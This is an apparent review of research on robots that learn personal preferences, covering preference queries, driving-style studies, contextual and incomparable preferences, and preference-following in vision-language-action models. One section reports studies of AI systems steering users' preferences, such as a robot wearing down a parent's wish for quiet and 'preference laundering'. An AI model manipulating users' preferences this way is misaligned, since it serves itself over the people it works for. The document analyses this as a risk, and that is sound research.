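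In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues applied this idea to simulated driving. They chose comparisons because people find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive manoeuvre or the motion of a many-jointed arm, and even harder to give it a numerical score. Their program constructs new pairs of manoeuvres instead of drawing them from a fixed list. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) explains that the program selects the question that will remove the most volume from the space of possible weights. The program learned the reward faster than versions that didn't select their questions or didn't construct them.

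*APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for active querying, reports that later researchers found volume removal to be an ill-posed optimisation problem and identified cases where it fails. The three-plan example shows how it can fail under the Bradley–Terry model. If the robot asks an owner to choose between two identical copies of plan A, each answer has a probability of one half under every weight vector. Either answer therefore counts as removing half the volume, as much as an answer about A and C, even though it reveals nothing about what the owner wants.

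*Information gain* avoids this problem by measuring how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights. It favours questions that the user would find easy but whose answers the program can't predict. For the two possible owners, asking about A and C yields 0.062 bits of information, asking about A and B yields 0.016, and asking about two copies of A yields nothing. A choice between two options can yield at most one bit, so the best of these questions yields only 6% of the maximum. The shortfall is mostly because people are assumed to answer inconsistently.

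*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the two criteria, volume removal and information gain, in simulation and with people. The robot learned from fewer answers when it used information gain. Letting users answer "About Equal" improved volume removal a great deal, but information gain still performed better. In a driving task and a ball-tossing task, participants also preferred the behaviour learned with information gain.

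Very different weights can lead to the same plan, so accurate weights are still not quite the goal. The weights (0.61, 0.39) and (1, 0) have a cosine similarity of just 0.84, yet both lead to plan A, while (0.62, 0.38) and (0.58, 0.42) have a similarity above 0.99 and lead to different plans. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) argues more generally that distances between reward parameters correlate poorly with differences in the behaviour the rewards produce. Its method instead selects questions by comparing the reward functions themselves. The same problem may explain why, in Hwang and colleagues' study, language scored below demonstrations on similarity but above them with human judges.

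### Questions that show the robot improving

A user who answers twenty questions also wants to see the robot improve. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, argue that choosing questions by information gain works against this. It tends to select behaviours that score equally under the current estimate of the user's weights, because the answer will break the tie. As the estimate approaches the user's true weights, the user also values these behaviours almost equally. In Dennler and colleagues' analysis, the behaviours then earn close to zero reward, so the user keeps seeing mediocre options even as the robot's estimate improves.

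CMA-ES, a well-known search algorithm, has the opposite weakness. It samples behaviours from a normal distribution and shifts the distribution towards those the user ranks highest. The options improve over time, but many are so similar that users have trouble telling them apart, which makes their rankings noisy.

Dennler and colleagues combine the two approaches in CMA-ES-IG:

1. The program draws many candidate behaviours from the cloud.
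2. It sorts them into clusters of similar behaviours and shows the user the centre of each cluster.
3. The user ranks the options from worst to best.
4. The program updates its belief about the user's weights by Bayes' rule. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the favourite among all the options, then the favourite among those left.
5. It moves the cloud towards the preferred behaviours and repeats the process.

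In simulations with 100 artificial users and 30 rankings each, CMA-ES-IG showed users better behaviours than either alternative at every problem size. But it learned the weights more accurately than information gain only when there were many weights. With 32 weights, its similarity to the true weights, averaged over the session, was 0.517, compared with 0.374 for information gain; with four weights, it was 0.882, compared with 0.928. So a robot with five named objectives, such as Hwang and colleagues', would probably learn its user's weights better with plain information gain.

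Results were similar in four simulated robot tasks with four weights each, and information gain was the most accurate in all of them. Dennler and colleagues conclude that CMA-ES-IG was never more than 0.03 worse, but in their averages for designing a robot's voice, CMA-ES-IG scored 0.801 and information gain 0.852, a gap of 0.05.

They then tested the methods on 14 university students aged 19 to 32. Each participant taught a robot arm to hand over a marker, a cup and a spoon, and taught Blossom, a small table-top robot, to express happiness, sadness and anger through gestures. Everyone used all three methods on both robots without knowing the methods' names, and ranked three behaviours at a time.

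| Method | Robot seemed to adapt (0–8) | Ease of use (0–8) | Average preference rank (0–2, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | **5.18** | **5.50** | **1.48** |
| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

Participants clearly preferred CMA-ES-IG overall. They also found it more adaptive than both alternatives and easier to use than CMA-ES, though its ease-of-use advantage over information gain was not statistically significant. These scores measure the experience of teaching the robot. The study doesn't show that participants ended up with behaviour they liked better, and in the simulations the least popular method was often the most accurate. The experience still matters in practice, because a method can't learn any more from people who give up halfway.

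In this study, a neural network compressed sampled motions into four numbers for the handovers and six for the gestures, and the program learned weights on those numbers. Unlike the features in Hwang and colleagues' work, these have no names such as "speed" or "quiet", so a user can't simply ask for more of one.

### Do people want what they demonstrate?

All these methods assume that people's input reflects what they want. For demonstrations, this assumption can fail even when the user performs the task competently. For example, a person may want a self-driving car to drive differently from how they drive.

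*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 15 students in a simulator. They first drove a 9.6-mile course. In a later session, they rode as passengers while the car drove parts of the course in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's. None of them knew that one of the styles was their own. The researchers had changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that participants wouldn't recognise their own driving.

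Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four test tasks, and the preferred styles were more defensive on average. Yet on each task, between 80% and 93% of participants preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, though they were often wrong about which one that was. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated strongly with that of the style they believed was closest to their own (0.86), but the style they believed was closest correlated only weakly with how they had actually driven (0.40).

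This is suggestive evidence from a small study. The main statistical test treats one person's ratings of different tasks as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result. On one task, participants preferred a style slightly more aggressive than their own. People also rated how much they liked each style and how similar it was to their own driving in the same interview, so they may have described whichever style they liked as similar to their own.

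Later studies with different designs also found that people often prefer another driving style to a copy of their own. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, used a simulator with a moving platform and secretly recorded how participants steered along a rural road. Ten of the 42 participants got motion sickness and did not finish. The other 32 rated their satisfaction out of ten, with averages of 8.34 for a passive style, 7.94 for a car that kept to the centre of the lane, 6.96 for a replay of their own steering and 5.73 for a sporty style.

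A replay reproduces a driver's wobbles along with their style, so clumsy steering in the simulator may explain part of its low score. Opinions of the replay also varied more than opinions of the passive style, which suggests that the replay suited some people well. But on average, this group preferred the passive style, a cautious setting that was the same for everyone, to a replay of their own driving.

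Some people want a car to drive more cautiously than they do, and others want it to drive more aggressively. *MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that learns a person's highway driving style from a demonstration, represents it with three numbers, and can then make it more cautious or more aggressive. Twenty-four people tried a copy of their own driving and both variations. More than a quarter preferred the cautious version, and more than a fifth preferred the aggressive one.

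Schrum and colleagues looked for traits that would predict the difference. Conscientious people tended to rate the cautious version above the copy, while people who reported driving fast tended to rate the aggressive version higher. The second result conflicts with earlier studies, in which aggressive drivers wanted a calmer car. Schrum and colleagues tested many correlations on a small sample and call the analysis exploratory, so it isn't yet a good basis for deciding how a person's car should drive.

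People can also adjust a car directly. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke had 14 people drive a simulator themselves and then set an automated car's driving style on a screen. The settings they chose often differed from their own driving. The automated car drove more slowly, accelerated more smoothly, stayed nearer the centre of the lane and left larger gaps than they had.

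By contrast, Delmas, Camps and colleagues (2023) report in *Should my automated car drive as I do?* that studies converge on finding that people benefit when a car mimics their driving, though few have examined how this depends on trust, weather or traffic. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure similarity. If people misjudge their own driving, researchers who ask them how similar a car feels will find that they like similar cars, while researchers who replay their actual driving may not. Schrum and colleagues also found that participants trusted a car more when they perceived it as similar to them, although the correlation was weak.

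It may also depend on which part of the driving the car copies. In a doctoral thesis, Peng found that matching users' own driving on measures such as speed could improve comfort, but copying the human pattern of sideways jerks could reduce it. A defensive style was the most comfortable overall, even for thrill-seekers.

The evidence on this gap comes from driving, where people demonstrate a familiar activity and then experience it from the passenger's seat. In Hwang and colleagues' study, users steered the robot itself to show how it should behave, so the gap may be smaller. A clumsy demonstration could still cause errors, because the policy would treat a bump into a table as a low weight on safety.

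A robot can learn what a user wants by starting with a demonstration and then asking for comparisons. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) combine the two because good demonstrations are hard to get in robotics and comparisons alone reveal a person's reward slowly. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* adds that the robot should process the demonstrations before it selects any comparisons, so that the comparisons address what is still uncertain.

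Comparisons can then correct a misleading demonstration, provided the program doesn't give the demonstration too much weight. Suppose someone's driving raises the program's probability that they favour speed to 0.9, but as a passenger they want quiet. Four choices of C over A would bring that probability below one half. If the program had given the demonstration enough weight to raise the probability to 0.999, it would take twelve.

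## What if a user's preferences do not fit a fixed set of weights?

Methods for finding a user's weights assume that the user has one weight vector over a known list of objectives, and that it stays the same while the robot asks its questions. But a user's preferences may depend on the room and the time of day. Users may also be unable to rank two options, care about something that isn't on the list of objectives, or change their minds. More questions of the same kind don't help in these cases, because the program would only fit the wrong model more precisely.

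### Weights that depend on the situation

No single vector suits a parent who wants quiet at midnight and speed in the morning, and few people would enter new weights every time the robot changed rooms. Sethuraman and colleagues have pretrained models set the weights instead:

1. A vision-language model looks at an image from the robot's camera and reports the type of room, the lighting, the objects and their rough distances, and whether anyone is there.
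2. When the user comments on the robot's behaviour, a language model turns the comment into a rule for a particular kind of situation. It can add, edit or delete rules in a stored list, but it refuses any that conflict with reaching the goal or avoiding collisions.
3. A second language-model call reads the scene and the rules, and outputs four weights between 0 and 1: for short routes, distance from objects, distance from people, and speed. These go into a weight-conditioned policy.

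The rules are in plain language, so a user who notices the robot moving very slowly through the kitchen can find the rule responsible and change it. A list of weights alone would not explain why the robot is moving slowly.

How well the last step works depends heavily on the language model. On 27 scenes with handmade target weights, the best model (Mistral-Large-2.1) was off by about 0.1 per weight and the worst (Gemini 2.0 Flash) by about 0.4. For comparison, a program that always answered 0.5 would be off by at most 0.5.

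Sethuraman and colleagues also ran a study in which 24 people looked at pictures of indoor scenes, described how a robot should move there, and rated the output of two language models on a seven-point scale. Mistral's rules scored 6.35 for interpretability and GPT-4o's scored 6.08. Participants also rated how relevant the rules behind each weight vector were and how clear its explanation was, and neither rating differed significantly between the models. No robot moved with those weights, so the study shows that people found the rules sensible, but not whether they would like the resulting behaviour.

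In separate runs, a Toyota assistance robot drove a fixed route in an office, a home kitchen and a supermarket, five times per setting, with instructions from the researchers. When they asked it to stay as far from people as possible, its average distance rose from 1.42 to 2.01 metres in the home, from 1.01 to 1.25 in the office and from 0.94 to 1.23 in the supermarket. When they asked it to slow down near people in the office, its speed fell from 0.23 to 0.09 metres per second.

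The robot handled the request for a short route in the home less well. The path shortened from 3.26 to 2.96 metres, but the robot's speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second, so the trip would have taken about 33 seconds instead of 14. A user who wanted a short route because they were in a hurry would have waited longer. The robot also stayed 1.94 metres from the person, almost as far as when the user asked only for distance. Sethuraman and colleagues don't discuss the slowdown. The language model may have chosen cautious values for the weights that the request left open, or the policy may not be able to change one aspect of its behaviour without changing others.

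The weights also lag behind changes in the scene. Describing a new scene took 9.6 seconds on average, and producing weights took another 3.3. Until the new weights arrive, the policy steers with the old ones. At 0.24 metres per second, the robot covers about three metres in that time, nearly the whole test route. The vision model also missed almost half the objects in test images, and Sethuraman and colleagues warn that the weights could change unexpectedly if it falsely detects a person or misses one. These models are several generations old, so newer ones would probably reduce both problems.

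In *Context Matters*, the source of the stove rules described earlier, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) keep the weights fixed and adjust the scores. They argue that a hot stove changes how much distance from it matters for safety, but not how much a person values safety over efficiency. Their *calibrated feature* adjusts an objective's raw score according to the state of the surroundings. For example, when the stove is off, every distance from it gets the same score.

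The same idea applies to plans A, B and C. Suppose a user gives speed and quiet equal weight, and the robot has learned that noise doesn't matter in an empty house. While a child is asleep, the plans earn 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, so the robot picks B, the compromise. When nobody is home, every plan gets the full score of 1 for quiet. The plans then earn 1, 0.8 and 0.5, so the robot picks A, the fast plan, even though the weights haven't changed.

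The robot learns the adjustment by showing the user two situations and asking which one better satisfies a single named objective, such as keeping away from the stove. With simulated users, this took about a tenth as many preference queries as a method that learned the effects of context implicitly from many tasks.

Both approaches require the robot to detect the relevant context. A camera can show that a bedroom is dark, but not that the user is late for a meeting. Sethuraman and colleagues' rules refer to rooms, lighting, people and objects, so a user in a hurry would still have to tell the robot.

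### When the user cannot choose

A tired parent asked to choose between plan A, which is fast and noisy, and plan C, which is slow and quiet, may say they can't. Christiano and colleagues discarded such answers. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats them as information, because they show where the objectives conflict.

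They allow four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or the two are incomparable. A small improvement to one option shows the difference between the last two answers. If A and C were equally good to the parent, making A slightly quieter would make the parent choose A. If they are incomparable, the parent still can't choose, because the slightly quieter A is still much noisier than C. Linear weighting can't represent incomparability, because either two scalarised rewards are equal or one is larger.

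Drago and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry model to all four answers. Let δ be the difference between the two options' reward vectors and d the number of objectives. Each answer gets a score h:

$$h_{\text{first}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i \qquad h_{\text{second}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i \qquad h_{\text{equal}} = \alpha \qquad h_{\text{incomparable}} = \gamma\sqrt{d}\;\mathrm{std}(\delta) + \beta$$

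The probability of an answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four answers' scores. α and β describe how readily the person calls options equal or incomparable, and γ describes how sensitive the person is to conflict. The standard deviation of δ is large when one option is far ahead on one objective and far behind on another, and zero when it leads by the same margin on all objectives. With one objective and only the first two answers, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

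The following examples score speed and quiet from 0 to 10, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5.

| Options | δ | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 0) and C (0, 10) | (10, −10) | <1% | <1% | <1% | **>99%** |
| B (6, 6) and a poor plan (1, 1) | (5, 5) | **98%** | <1% | 2% | <1% |
| B (6, 6) and an identical plan | (0, 0) | 17% | 17% | **48%** | 17% |

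Drago and colleagues call a model *compliant* if its most probable answer is a clear preference when one option is vastly better on every objective, "equal" when the options don't differ, and "incomparable" when each is vastly better on at least one objective. They prove that with two or more objectives, no compliant model has a convex loss.

The *loss* for an answer is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and training searches for the rewards with the lowest total loss. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so a program that keeps going downhill reaches the best fit. The loss for "incomparable" is not convex. In the example, when a person calls two plans incomparable, the loss is 0.004 at δ = (10, −10), rises to 1.74 at (0, 0) and falls back to 0.004 at (−10, 10). The two opposite values fit equally well because the answer shows that the plans conflict but not which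 one is faster. A model could flatten the hill between them by giving "incomparable" the same probability all along this line, but then the loss for one of the other answers could not be convex.

A local search such as gradient descent may therefore settle on rewards that aren't the best fit. Drago and colleagues' bound on the resulting error contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data and grows with the share of "incomparable" answers. For two objectives, they find the best fit by solving a finite number of convex problems. They leave the case of three objectives open.

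Even unlimited answers would not be enough to fully identify the rewards. With two objectives, the answers don't determine which is speed and which is quiet, or how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of rewards explain the answers equally well. The guarantees about the Pareto front hold only up to three objectives, so they don't cover Hwang and colleagues' search robot, which has five. Beyond three objectives, a version of this model that meets all its requirements can also class two options as incomparable when one is better on every objective. This can happen because the standard deviation reflects differences in the size of an option's advantages, as well as cases where each option is better on some objectives.

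Questions about one objective at a time, which Mu and colleagues analysed, avoid the problem of telling the objectives apart. Even if the robot understands that a parent can't choose between A and C, it still has to fetch the object tonight. It could choose a compromise such as B or ask a more specific question, but the four-answer model doesn't specify which it should do.

### Objectives that nobody wrote down

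A person might push a robot arm down because they want the cup it is carrying closer to the table. If the robot has no objective for distance from the table, an ordinary learning program will still fit the weights to the push, and may change behaviour the person was happy with.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot estimate how well any of its available weights explain what the person did. The robot does this by inferring the scale of the rewards, which designers usually fix in advance. If some set of weights explains a person's push well, the estimated scale is high and the robot learns from the push as usual. If none does, the estimated scale is close to zero and the robot barely changes its weights.

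Twelve people tested this by correcting a robot arm in four household tasks. When a correction concerned something outside the robot's objectives, the robot that estimated the scale came closer to the intended behaviour than one with a fixed scale. The two did not differ significantly when the correction concerned a known objective. Participants also reported having to undo less unwanted learning with the robot that estimated the scale. The researchers told participants what behaviour to teach, so the study doesn't show how well the method works with people's own preferences.

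The method can fail when a missing objective resembles a known one. In another test, people guided the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no objective for this. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and from one such path the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. A longer list of objectives makes this mistake more likely, because some combination of weights will fit almost any single correction. Even when the method works, the robot learns only that an objective is missing, and the user has to supply it.

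*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes one way to do so, called *feature traces*. To teach a robot not to pass over a laptop, the user guides it several times from above the laptop to somewhere further away, and a neural network learns a score that falls along each path. The paper itself proposes that the user move the object instead, while the robot's path stays the same. Only the moved object can then explain the difference, whereas an ordinary correction changes many things at once.

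An objective may also be on the robot's list but get little attention in the demonstrations. Someone focused on keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at varying distances, either because they don't care about the laptop or because they can't attend to everything. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, treat large variation between demonstrations as a warning sign. Their robot tells the user which objective it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations with that objective in mind. People gave more informative demonstrations after this explanation than after no guidance or after just watching the robot. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses such warning signs to choose comparisons rather than to request new demonstrations.

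Users can also name a missing objective in words. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a user tells the robot not to spill coffee on their laptop, and a language model edits the list of objectives. It adds distance from the laptop, broadens this to distance from electronics, and removes an irrelevant objective about a wooden bowl. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations.

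In seven simple navigation scenarios, this system, called FLEX, scored between 0.91 and 1, where 1 is the best possible. A system that could only add objectives scored as low as 0.59. Twelve people then used FLEX and two alternatives to correct a simulated robot arm, and rated FLEX best at understanding what they meant. Again, the researchers had set the preferences in advance.

This method's developers acknowledge that it breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. The language model relies on what people usually mean, so if a user wants the robot to avoid the laptop because it sits on a wobbly stand, the robot may start avoiding phones and still knock over a vase on a similar stand. This limitation is serious because personalisation has most to offer users with unusual preferences, whom a shared reward serves worst. Merker and colleagues' method may have a similar limitation,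 since a language model first judges which objectives are likely to matter and may leave out an unusual concern.

Sometimes a user wants a certain amount of something, not as much as possible. A user may want a robot to pass about a metre away, because closer is alarming and further away blocks the hall. A weight on distance can only push the robot outwards more or less strongly. *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, by Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, lets users ask for changes from the current behaviour, such as softer or faster movement, and stop when it looks right. The program learns each attribute from clips ordered by how strongly they show it. In tests on four tasks with nine attributes, users needed about ten rounds of feedback, less than a tenth of what standard preference learning required. But somebody has to order the clips first, so users can adjust only the attributes a developer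 has prepared.

### Preferences that change, sometimes because of the robot

What users want can change as they get to know a robot. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed blind people who used a navigation robot repeatedly. One participant at first refused to let the robot deal with other people on their behalf, because they saw independence as part of their identity. Later they let it do so in noisy places, and found it better than they were at getting people to move. A robot that had fixed its model of this person's preferences after the first session would have been wrong about what they wanted later.

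A program that assumes fixed preferences also takes longer to detect a change the more answers it has collected. In the earlier example with two possible owners, each choice of C cancels one choice of A. An owner who has picked A 100 times and then starts to want quiet must pick C 100 times just to bring the probability back to one half. If the program instead reduces the influence of all earlier answers by a tenth whenever a new one arrives, seven choices of C are enough, however many times the owner picked A before.

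But a program that quickly discards old answers will also overreact to a few careless ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests weighting answers differently when a person has legitimately changed their mind, and using noise-resistant methods when they are merely inconsistent. It is often hard to tell the two apart. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of long-term personalisation, assumes that preferences change in groups, as when a new job alters someone's commute, work habits and spending. If so, several weights shifting at once would be better evidence of a real change than one weight drifting.

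Even when a user's preferences have really changed, it may be unclear whether the robot should follow the earlier ones or the later ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes between learning and a genuine change in values. If a user gives up the quiet setting after discovering how slow it is, their new preference is better informed, and the robot has good reason to follow it. If they have just come to care less about quiet, neither preference is better informed.

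The choice matters more when the robot can cause the change. Suppose a parent starts with weights (0.2, 0.8), so the quiet plan C earns 0.8 a night and the noisy plan A earns 0.2. After three nights of noise, the parent gives up on quiet and their weights become (0.95, 0.05), so A now earns 0.95. If a robot learns to maximise the parent's satisfaction as judged each night, and plans more than 15 nights ahead, its best strategy is to choose A every night, even though A is always the worst of the three plans by the parent's original weights.

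In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study such cases with a model in which an AI system's actions can change the person's reward function as well as the world. In their main example, a system can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist, who then wants to see more conspiracy theories. Because the user's original self would never want this and the later self always would, no behaviour is best by both standards.

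The obvious remedies have their own problems. A robot that always used the parent's original weights would have no reason to try to change them, but it would still creep around the house after the child had grown up and left home. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man most wants to be a poet but would hate the life, so an assistant that serves his original ambition makes him miserable. Judging everything by the person's final preferences is worse, because any influence then counts as a success if the person ends up approving of it.

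Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards. The most cautious permits only behaviour that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as the system doing nothing. This rules out harmful influence, but often leaves doing nothing as the only option. They conclude that all eight either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical, so designers have to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

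A short planning horizon reduces a robot's incentive to change its user's preferences. Hwang and colleagues train their policy on single searches, without a simulated user who adapts, so it can't learn to wear users down. The incentive could appear if a company trained its robots on satisfaction ratings collected over months. Short horizons don't remove every such incentive, as Carroll and colleagues show with clickbait, which gains attention immediately and loses trust later. A robot with no incentive to change its user may still do so by accident, and Carroll and colleagues argue that leaving influence out of the model doesn't prevent this.

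Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further, arguing that AI systems can't avoid shaping preferences because even asking about a preference can alter it. They cite experiments in which people judged the same medical treatment more favourably when the description gave survival rates instead of death rates. Other studies found that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. A user who has never thought about robot noise may therefore form a preference while answering fifty questions about it. Kanwal and Tran want designers to limit this influence rather than try to eliminate it, so that people's preferences develop without manipulation and in ways they would endorse on reflection.

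Some supporters of personalisation share the concern. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users towards commercially or politically useful preferences while appearing to serve their wishes. The system's knowledge of each user makes this easier.

So far, the evidence from robots is more reassuring about deliberate influence. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports online and in-person studies in which existing methods influenced people for a few interactions, then failed as people adapted. Those methods treated the way a person responds to the robot as fixed. A personalised robot keeps updating its model of the user, so its influence might last longer.

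## Do robots run by large pretrained models follow personal preferences?

A user could state a preference in words and rely on a large pretrained model to make the robot follow it, without estimating weights. Hwang and colleagues' robot also accepts sentences, but a language model turns them into weights before the robot moves. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements directly, without that step. In another common design, a vision-language model serves as a planner, choosing the next action, such as mopping up a spill, and other software carries it out.

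Words can express preferences that no engineer has turned into an objective, such as picking up a mug by its handle. But the user can't see how the robot will trade one goal against another. A parent who sets weights of 0.2 on speed and 0.8 on quiet can read them, and adjust them slightly if the robot is too slow. If the parent instead asks a VLA to be quiet, they can't tell how much speed the robot will give up, or whether the word "quiet" affects its movements at all.

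### Why a model may ignore the instruction

Developers train vision-language-action models (VLAs) mostly by imitation, adjusting the model to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible given the images and the instruction. If the demonstrations always show the same behaviour in a given scene, the images alone are enough to predict it, so the model can ignore the instruction and still imitate perfectly.

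In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem by asking a robot to do the opposite of what its training data showed, which was robots clearing up by putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a separate tub. Their new five-billion-parameter VLA did much better at this than their earlier models.

Ai and colleagues' training prompts also describe how long each demonstration took, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. In principle, a user could ask for a slower run. But Ai and colleagues always request top quality, no mistakes and a fast run, because they use these labels to learn from data of mixed quality. They can also strengthen the labels' effect by comparing the movements the model would make with and without them, then pushing further in the direction of the difference. This adjusts how strongly the labels count, but it doesn't let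 a user choose how much speed to give up for quiet.

### Completing the task but missing the preference

A robot that ignores a preference may still complete the task, so a benchmark that measures only success would miss the failure. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, score the two separately. Their 312 simulated tasks each combine a household goal and layout with a stated preference or with none. They use 37 preferences of three types:

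- Motion preferences concern the robot's path or speed, such as avoiding part of the table.
- Skill preferences concern how it performs a step, such as putting a mug down with the handle facing outward.
- User profiles affect what it chooses. If the owner likes to protect table surfaces, the robot should put the mug on a coaster.

Each run gets a satisfaction score of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, and a run that fails the task scores 0. Li and colleagues tested six VLAs that had no training on these preferences. The strongest, π0.5, completed 97.6% of tasks when no preference was stated. The table shows its results with stated preferences, as percentages, before and after the researchers fine-tuned it on demonstrations of robots following those preferences.

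| Preference type | Before: success | Before: satisfaction | Fine-tuned: success | Fine-tuned: satisfaction | Fine-tuned, new layout: satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.5 | 24.4 | 90.0 | 85.4 | 43.4 |
| Skill | 100 | 25.0 | 78.9 | 76.7 | 26.9 |
| User profile | 19.1 | 19.1 | 86.7 | 85.2 | 20.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the robot completed nearly every motion and skill task, but its successful runs earned only a quarter of the available satisfaction on average. Even some of that may be luck. For runs without a stated preference, Li and colleagues report only task success, so it is unclear how often the robot would have met the preference anyway. With user profiles, success fell as well, because the profile changes which object or destination is correct. (The overall satisfaction reported for this model, 37.9%, is higher than all three category scores, so it can't be their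 average.)

Fine-tuning raised satisfaction to 82% overall, so these models can learn to follow preferences. But satisfaction fell to 28% with the same tasks and preferences in an unfamiliar layout, which a home robot would face whenever somebody moved the furniture. For skill preferences, most of this drop came from failing the task, since the robot satisfied the preference in nearly all the runs it completed.

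Spreading the same number of demonstrations over five layouts worked better than concentrating them in two. Adding demonstrations of the same tasks without a preference also helped, probably because the model could then learn which differences in behaviour came from the preference and which came from the layout.

People often hint at what they want, so Li and colleagues also tested prompts that gave context instead of a direct request. For example, instead of asking the robot to speed up, they told it that guests would use the items immediately. A model fine-tuned only on preference data scored 43% for satisfaction on these prompts, while one trained on a mixture of preference data and ordinary tasks scored 70%. However, the mixture lowered satisfaction of directly stated motion preferences from 85% to 66%.

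Combining preferences was even harder. With a weight-conditioned policy, a user who wants both quiet and caution can put weight on both. Li and colleagues taught a VLA two preferences separately and then requested both together. Satisfaction was only 25%, compared with 58% for the preferences it had trained on. In a reverse test, they trained the model on one preference alone and on both together, then requested only the other preference. The model completed 37.5% of these tasks but never satisfied the preference.

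Conflicting requests often led to failure rather than a compromise. When a preference was incompatible with the task, the robot followed the task in 33% of runs, followed the preference in 29% and did neither in 37.5%. These percentages could come from as few as 24 runs, so the differences between them mean little. When two preferences conflicted, satisfaction fell from 63% to 48%, even though the robot got credit for satisfying either one. The benchmark doesn't test whether a robot notices a conflict or asks what to do.

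The tests all ran in simulation, with preferences that the researchers chose and software could score. Fifteen people rated the preferences 8.35 out of 10 for plausibility, but no robot had to satisfy a participant's own preference. The results therefore show how well VLAs follow stated preferences, which is necessary but not sufficient for personalisation.

### Learning a new task without losing control

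Teaching a VLA to follow preferences requires demonstrations with labels that describe how the robot did the task, and labelling every new task is expensive. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, have the model produce the labels for new tasks:

1. On tasks that already have labels, the model learns to act on a stated preference, such as "grasp low", and also to recognise from a short clip which preference a demonstration shows.
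2. The researchers freeze a copy of the recogniser and use it to label demonstrations of a new task.
3. They fine-tune the policy on the new demonstrations with these labels added to the instructions.

The simulation tests covered five preferences, each with two options: grasp height, release height, distance from an obstacle, grasp direction, and placement in the centre or a corner. The recogniser labelled 96.4% of the new demonstrations correctly. The finished policy followed the requested preference in 83.8% of runs, compared with 59.4% for a policy fine-tuned on the new task without labels. A robot that ignored the request would match it about half the time, so fine-tuning without labels left the policy only slightly responsive to requests. Task success was almost the same for the two policies, at 89.2% and 88.0% respectively.

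Further tests on two of the preferences show where the control is lost. All the policies in this table start from the same model (again in percentages):

| Training on the new task | Placement: success | Placement: preference followed | Grasp height: success | Grasp height: preference followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 80 | 85 | 88 |
| Demonstrations without labels | 69 | 52 | 95 | 50 |
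| Demonstrations with inferred labels | 86 | 83 | 95 | 90 |
| Demonstrations with correct labels | 84 | 98 | 98 | 96 |

Before fine-tuning, the model could follow preferences on tasks it had not been trained on. Fine-tuning without labels removed that ability, even though the new demonstrations showed both options equally often. A manufacturer that taught its robots a new chore in the usual way could therefore leave owners unable to control how the robots do it, and tests of task success would not reveal the problem.

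The method also worked on a real robot arm, which learned preferences for passing an obstacle in a pick-and-place task and for taking shots in air hockey, then applied them to pushing a bowl and to billiards. The arm followed the request in 37 of 40 trials, compared with 21 of 40 for fine-tuning without labels. In simulation, the method followed two preferences at once in 93.8% of runs, far better than the VLA in Li and colleagues' combination test, but Hong and colleagues included all four combinations in the training data.

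Their robot can follow only the options it learned at the start, and the new demonstrations must include the behaviour the user wants. A user can ask for a low grasp or a high one, but not for one slightly lower than last time. *TacStyle* (2026) separates the task from the style in which the robot performs it, and is designed to accept both absolute requests, such as "close gently", and relative ones, such as "more gently than before".

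### Bringing back adjustable objectives

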